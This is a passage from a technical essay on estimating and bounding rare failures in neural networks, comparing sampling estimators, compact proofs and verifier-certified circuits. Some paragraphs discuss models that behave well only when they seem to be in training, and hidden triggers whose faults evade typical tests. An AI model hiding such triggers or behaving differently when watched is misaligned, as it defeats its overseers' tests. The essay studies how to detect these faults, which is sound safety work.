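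| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still typically off by a factor of four to seven. Quadratic logit decomposition didn't match it even with many more samples, so the remaining error came from treating the two parts of the decomposition as independent.

These figures also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many of the raw estimates were 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison on the same networks without the adjustment. The importance sampling methods often returned 0 for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition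 avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that divides one very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each of which one in ten cases survives. The method starts with a population of activations and keeps those in which the target token comes closest to being the top choice. It copies the survivors, moves each copy at random subject to a distribution fitted to real activations, and then repeats with a higher threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each step.

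Which method is best depends on how much each kind of error matters. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer networks and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The new method's errors also varied more across tokens, and some of its estimates were far too low. The true values are also uncertain, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 2³² inputs.

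Parulekar and Liu describe other recent work on slightly different questions. Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast how the risk of a rare behaviour grows with the number of queries by applying extreme value statistics to a smaller test. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often repeated sampling from a fixed prompt would give a harmful reply. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then reweight the results to correct for this.

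### What these estimates assume

Each method would usually miss the one-in-a-million trigger. The 65,536 activations would include a trigger only about 6% of the time. Without one, r is 0 and the margin is 5 in every sample, so any distribution fitted to those margins gives a failure probability of 0. Recombining the pieces can't help, because every recombination also has a margin of 5.

Suppose instead that r followed a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.05. It would fall below −5 on about one input in a million, so the network would fail just as often. But we could now estimate that failure rate from 65,536 ordinary samples, because they determine the standard deviation to within about 0.3%. Extrapolation works if failures are an extreme form of the variation seen on ordinary inputs, but not if they come from a separate mechanism that is normally inactive.

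Importance sampling depends on finding an input that produces the failure. If the trigger is a phrase of several tokens and r stays at 0 until the whole phrase is present, changing one token at a time doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the outputs as random immediately gives the probability of that hash. Importance sampling also needs the exact probability of each input under D, which is easy to calculate for independent tokens but not for natural text.

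Parulekar and Liu warn that the sampler in the activation methods may find an activation that no real text could produce. They call their estimates diagnostic evidence to use alongside tests on real inputs, not certified bounds. All the results come from small transformers and single-token outputs, while the behaviours that worry Wu and Hilton usually involve long sequences of output or actions in the world.

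Wu and Hilton nevertheless think such estimates could help detect a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training. Someone could design a distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model might meet in use, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on it. Catastrophe would need to be defined strictly enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident. Training the model to lower a good estimate could also make the failure less likely, without anyone having to find an example of it.

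### When typical behaviour is enough

The strongest argument for average-case tests is scale. Causal scrubbing takes a lot of compute, but simple ablations take little more than running the network, and researchers have run them on language models with billions of parameters. The compact proofs that give useful bounds on accuracy are for toy networks. Redwood Research compared its aim for causal scrubbing to property-based testing, in which a program generates many test cases from a stated rule. A researcher can write down a hypothesis, let a program derive the activation swaps that test it, and revise the hypothesis after seeing the score. The team improved its account of induction heads this way, and doubted that informal checks would have improved it as much.

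These tests also run the trained weights on inputs that people use. A poor score on a proof may only reflect a loose relaxation, but a divergence of 8.83 on an ordinary prompt is a real difference between a circuit and its network. A failed test is therefore much more informative than a passed one, since poor results on typical inputs are enough to reject an explanation without any result about rare ones.

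Many uses of an explanation depend only on typical inputs. For example, a developer may want to know why a model does well on a benchmark, or which components they can remove without raising the average loss much. Causal scrubbing can hardly tell apart two features that nearly always occur together, and Redwood Research notes that how much this matters depends on the kind of reliability one needs. The confusion may be harmless for predicting ordinary text, but it matters more to someone who has to know what the network will do on the few inputs where only one of the features occurs.

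## What worst-case bounds show about rare inputs

A proof that uses pessimal ablation assumes the worst about the unexplained parts of a network, but it may still allow failures on rare inputs. The proofs for the largest-of-four models establish a lower bound on an average, E[f(x)] ≥ b, and an average can stay high while the network fails on every input of some rare kind. Knowing what a network will do on a few unusual inputs requires a claim about those particular inputs, so it matters whether a proof takes the worst case over inputs or only over the unexplained parts.

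### Worst remainder, worst input, worst distribution

Write f(x, r) for the score on input x when the remainder takes the value r. "Worst case" can then mean any of these:

- The worst remainder is the value of r, within a proved range, that gives the lowest f(x, r) on a given input.
- The worst input is the x, within some set, on which the network scores lowest when it runs normally.
- The worst distribution is the one, within some set of input distributions, under which the network's average score is lowest.

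A compact proof assumes the worst remainder but still averages over inputs from one fixed distribution D. Suppose a network has ten equally likely inputs, and a researcher proves that it answers nine of them correctly whatever the remainder does. The proved accuracy is 90%, but the score on the worst input may be 0. If the researcher allows every distribution, the worst one gives the same score as the worst input, because it can put all its weight on that input. If the researcher allows only distributions that resemble D, the worst of them scores somewhere between the average over D and the worst input.

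### The inputs that a compact proof certifies

The largest-of-four task has 16,777,216 equally likely inputs. On average over the 151 models, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.9531, which allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, while the models actually give about 13,400. The bound alone doesn't identify which inputs the network gets wrong, so it doesn't rule out an error on any particular sequence.

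To calculate the bound in the inequality, the program C divides the sequences into about 6,300 classes by their largest number, their last number, and how many of their first three positions hold a number smaller than the largest. For each class, C lists the smaller numbers that pass the worst-case check, and it counts a sequence as correct only if all the smaller numbers in its first three positions are on the list.

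Anyone with these lists can check a single sequence. In (10, 20, 50, 30), the largest number is 50, the last is 30, and the smaller numbers in the first three positions are 10 and 20. If both are on the list for that class, the model outputs 50. The check doesn't use the sequence's probability, so the guarantee is the same however often the sequence occurs.

If 10 is not on the list, the proof doesn't show whether the model gets this sequence right. The model probably does, since on the averaged figures it is wrong on only about 1.7% of the uncertified sequences. But a valid proof can't certify a wrong answer, so all the model's mistakes are among these sequences. A researcher could find them all by running the model on the 787,000 uncertified sequences, less than 5% of the total.

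For sequences of 20 numbers, about 12% of the roughly 10³⁶ sequences are uncertified, which is far too many to run. A researcher can still concentrate tests on the uncertified inputs. If 5% of inputs are uncertified and 10,000 random tests among them find no failure, the failure rate among them is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, and the overall rate is below 0.0015%. Ordinary random testing would need about 200,000 tests without a failure to reach the same limit. Tests of the uncertified inputs could still miss a sufficiently rare kind of failure.

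Uncertified inputs often belong to classes that are easy to describe, and a bound that is high on average can guarantee nothing for a whole class. The head fails to copy roughly the seven smallest numbers, so the proof can certify few if any of the 2,401 sequences that contain only numbers from 0 to 6. The sub-cubic proof also leaves out sequences whose two largest numbers are close together.

A proof about accuracy can count difficult inputs as wrong because the error on each input is at most 1. Loss has no upper limit, so a proof about average loss needs a proved limit on the loss of every input, however rare. Gross and colleagues note that the sub-cubic proof would need an extra calculation to bound the loss on the sequences it now counts as wrong. If the best provable limit on loss were 40 for one in every thousand sequences, those sequences would add 0.04 to the bound on average loss.

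### When the inputs change

A proved bound weakens under a new input distribution in the same way as the limit from a clean test. The failure rate under D is at most 1 − b, so if no input becomes more than k times as likely,

failure rate under the new distribution ≤ k(1 − b).

This limit reaches 100%, and so gives no information, when k is 1/(1 − b). For the cubic proof, that happens at about 21.

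| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Sequences it leaves uncertified | Largest k with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 13,400 | about 1,250 |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 787,000 | about 21 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 5.0 million | about 3.4 |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 28.3% | 12.0 million | about 1.4 |

If all four numbers came from 32 to 63, each remaining sequence would be 16 times as likely as before, and the cubic proof would allow a failure rate of up to 75%. If all four came from 0 to 6, the proof would give no useful limit, and the model does fail on those sequences.

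The formula uses only the number b, but the lists behind it often support a much better guarantee. In an earlier example, C certified 6,912 of the 7,500 sequences in the class with largest number 50, last number 30 and two smaller numbers. If a new distribution produced only that class, with every sequence equally likely, k would be more than 2,000 and the formula would guarantee nothing. The lists would still show that the model gets at least 92% of these sequences right.

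Gross and colleagues describe the same approach in general terms. Their proofs bound performance separately on each part of the input space, so a researcher can reweight the parts to suit any distribution over valid sequences. They warn that the result may be poor if the distribution is far from uniform, because C may have done too little computation on the inputs that have become common. If the distribution the network will be used on is unknown, they suggest choosing a D broad enough to cover the possibilities.

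A broad D ensures that C considers every input, but the average still isn't useful against an attacker who can choose the input, because the attacker needs to find only one of the roughly 13,400 mistakes. The certified sequences are safe from this attacker, though the others may not be. A developer could use the lists as a filter, accepting the network's answer only on certified sequences and rejecting about 5% of uniformly random sequences.

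### The one-in-a-million fault under a bound

In the example with a rare trigger, the explained part favours the right answer by 5 logits on every input. The remainder contributes 0, except on one input in a million, where it contributes −20 and the network fails. Mean ablation gave 100% accuracy, and resampling recovered 100% of the performance. A proof's result depends on what the researcher can establish about the remainder.

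| Proved fact about the remainder | Inputs that remain uncertified | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| It is always between −20 and 0 | All | 0% |
| It is 0 unless the input contains a certain word, found in one input in a thousand | Those with the word | 99.9% |
| It is 0 unless the input is the trigger | The trigger | 99.9999% |

A proof that uses only the remainder's range gives a worst-case margin of 5 − 20 = −15 on every input, so it certifies nothing. To do better, the researcher has to prove when the remainder can be nonzero, and any correct statement of that condition has to include the trigger. The explanation that only the explained part matters passes both ablation tests, but it requires the remainder to be harmless on every input, which is false and so can't be proved.

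To prove the bound, the researcher therefore has to include the rare mechanism in the explanation, and a higher bound requires a fuller account of it. At 99.9%, the researcher knows not to rely on the network when the word is present, but doesn't know that it fails on only one in a thousand of those inputs. A researcher satisfied with 99.9% can stop there and never learn what the trigger is. Attempting a proof doesn't by itself identify the trigger either. At most, the failed calculation shows that the problem is a remainder near −20, and the researcher then has to work out which weights could produce that value and on which inputs.

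A perfect network whose remainder is always 0 also gets a bound of 0% if nobody can prove a tighter range than −20 to 0, so the 0% is not evidence of a fault.

The 99.9999% figure also combines two claims: that the network is right on every input except the trigger, which the researcher proves from the weights, and that the trigger has a probability of one in a million under D. In the largest-of-four task, the researcher can calculate the probabilities by simple counting, but for ordinary text they can only estimate them from a sample. Even an exact description of the exceptions is sometimes not enough to calculate their probability. If the remainder were −20 whenever the SHA-256 hash of the input began with a certain 20 bits, about one input in a million should qualify, but nobody knows how to prove how many do. The proof that every other input is safe would still hold.

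### Circuits certified over whole regions

Compact proofs are written for one kind of network at a time, whereas neural network verifiers are general programs. A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of an unacceptable output, and determines whether any allowed input produces one. The set can be a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one, so the result covers infinitely many untested inputs. For networks made of linear pieces, such as those with ReLUs, a verifier can solve the problem exactly, but in practice it often uses a relaxation to save computation.

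In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to find circuits, and they describe their work as the first to do so. They certify two properties, both of which require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's.

- Input robustness fixes everything outside the circuit at constant values, such as zero, and requires agreement on every input in a region around a set of sample inputs.
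- Patching robustness keeps the circuit's input at one of the samples and lets the values outside the circuit vary. It requires agreement for every set of values that those components take together when the network runs on some input in the region.

Patching robustness is the worst-case version of resample ablation, because the verifier has to cover every replacement input in the region instead of one drawn at random. A verifier normally examines one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a larger one and ask whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. The two halves receive the same input for input robustness and different inputs for patching robustness, where the full network also supplies the activations for the positions outside the circuit in the copy.

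If the region includes the trigger from the previous example, a circuit made of the explained part alone fails both tests, however unlikely the trigger is. On the trigger, the circuit's margin is 5 and the network's is −15. On an ordinary input, the trigger is one of the possible replacements and gives a remainder of −20. If the region excludes the trigger, the circuit passes.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers like those in verification researchers' annual competition. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The circuits were made up of neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image, for the other datasets. The search started with the whole network and removed one component at a time, as long as the remaining circuit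 passed the test. Hadad and colleagues ran the search with ordinary tests and with the verifier, then checked how many of the circuits found with ordinary tests were robust over the whole region.

| Dataset | Input-robust, found by sampling inputs | Patching-robust, found with zero ablation | Patching-robust, found with mean ablation | Average time to find a verified circuit (input, patching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
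| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% | 50 min, 90 min |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% | 10 min, 12 min |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 17 min, 48 min |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 min, 3 min |

The circuits found with the verifier were all robust by construction, since the search removed a component only if the verifier confirmed that the circuit stayed robust. The ordinary circuits often failed, even though the regions were small neighbourhoods of the sample inputs. The verified circuits were about the same size as the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, for example, input-robust circuits averaged 19 filters, compared with 16 for those found by sampling. So the ordinary searches had mostly kept the wrong components rather than too few. The verified searches were slower, as each ordinary search took less than a second on average.

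These guarantees cover strange combinations of tiny pixel changes to the sampled images, even ones that would never occur in a billion photographs. Like ordinary tests, they don't cover kinds of image that resemble none of the samples. The trigger in the example is more likely to be an image of this kind.

The guarantee also covers only agreement between the circuit and the network, so both could be wrong on the same input. Proving that the network answers correctly requires a proof about the circuit too. If the circuit's margin for the right answer is at least 5 throughout a region, and the network's margin never differs from it by more than 1 there, the network's margin is at least 4, so it answers correctly throughout the region. This could be easier than analysing the full network directly if the circuit is small and well understood, although the verifier still has to process the full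 network to establish the agreement.

Enlarging a circuit can break it, because a new component may push against the right answer while the component that normally cancels it is still missing. Hadad and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the replacement region includes the whole input region, and the network's possible activations include every mixture of partial activations from different inputs. Under these conditions, the simple search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it. Bushnaq and colleagues would also need a guarantee that enlarging a circuit can't break it to merge explanations of different inputs, since merging adds the pieces of one explanation to the other. The condition about mixtures is demanding. Li and Janson argued that combining individually realistic activations almost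 always gives a combination the network never produces, so a researcher would probably have to certify the circuit against a larger, partly unrealistic set.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. The method uses a set of example images to find the circuit, or part of an image network, that represents a concept such as "African crocodile". It certifies that the circuit is stable when someone edits that set, which protects against circuits that depend on accidents of the examples. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than those from other methods, used up to 80% fewer components, and remained reliable on images unlike the examples. The stability is proved, but the better performance on unusual images is a measurement, so it may not hold for images that weren't tested.

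### Specifications, scale and empty bounds

A proof needs an exact set of inputs and an exact definition of success. Both are easy to specify in the largest-of-four task but hard in almost any other. Nobody has a formula for the images a camera will produce or the text users will type, so Hadad and colleagues use neighbourhoods of sample images instead.

For a language model, one could follow the suggestion of a broad D and include every string of tokens up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A proof that the model behaves well on 99.9999% of them would leave about 10⁸⁸ exceptions, enough to include every sentence anyone has ever written. The average over such a broad set is therefore almost worthless. A useful proof would need classes that follow the structure of language, so that the certified classes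 include the sentences people use.

Defining success is no easier when the concern is harmful behaviour. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by proving something simpler. They can define agreement between a circuit and its network by choosing a tolerance, and they may be able to define catastrophe if, as Wu and Hilton suggest, the definition covers only extreme cases. But the proof then supports only the simpler claim, and someone still has to argue informally that this claim covers the behaviour people are worried about.

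Scale is a harder limit at present. The compact proofs of accuracy are for toy networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. They expect their method to improve as verifiers do, which they say is happening quickly, and suggest that future versions could give probabilistic guarantees. Gross and colleagues had mixed results on larger tasks. The cubic proof still takes little compute, but with ten numbers in the sequence, doubling the vocabulary from 64 to 128 lowers its guarantee from 91.4% to 88.2%. The largest input shift it can tolerate falls from a k of about 12 to about 8.5. These small losses matter more for rare inputs than for the average, because the uncertified share grows by more than a third.

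A vacuous bound doesn't show whether the network is safe or dangerous. Defenders of proofs can point out that this failure is at least visible, since nobody would be reassured by a guarantee of 0%, whereas the faulty network got a perfect score on the resampling test. The difference matters most if someone might have hidden a fault in the network, because that person can make sure typical inputs never reveal it. But for large models the choice is usually between a test and no useful bound, which leaves developers with the 3/n limit on failures under the test distribution.
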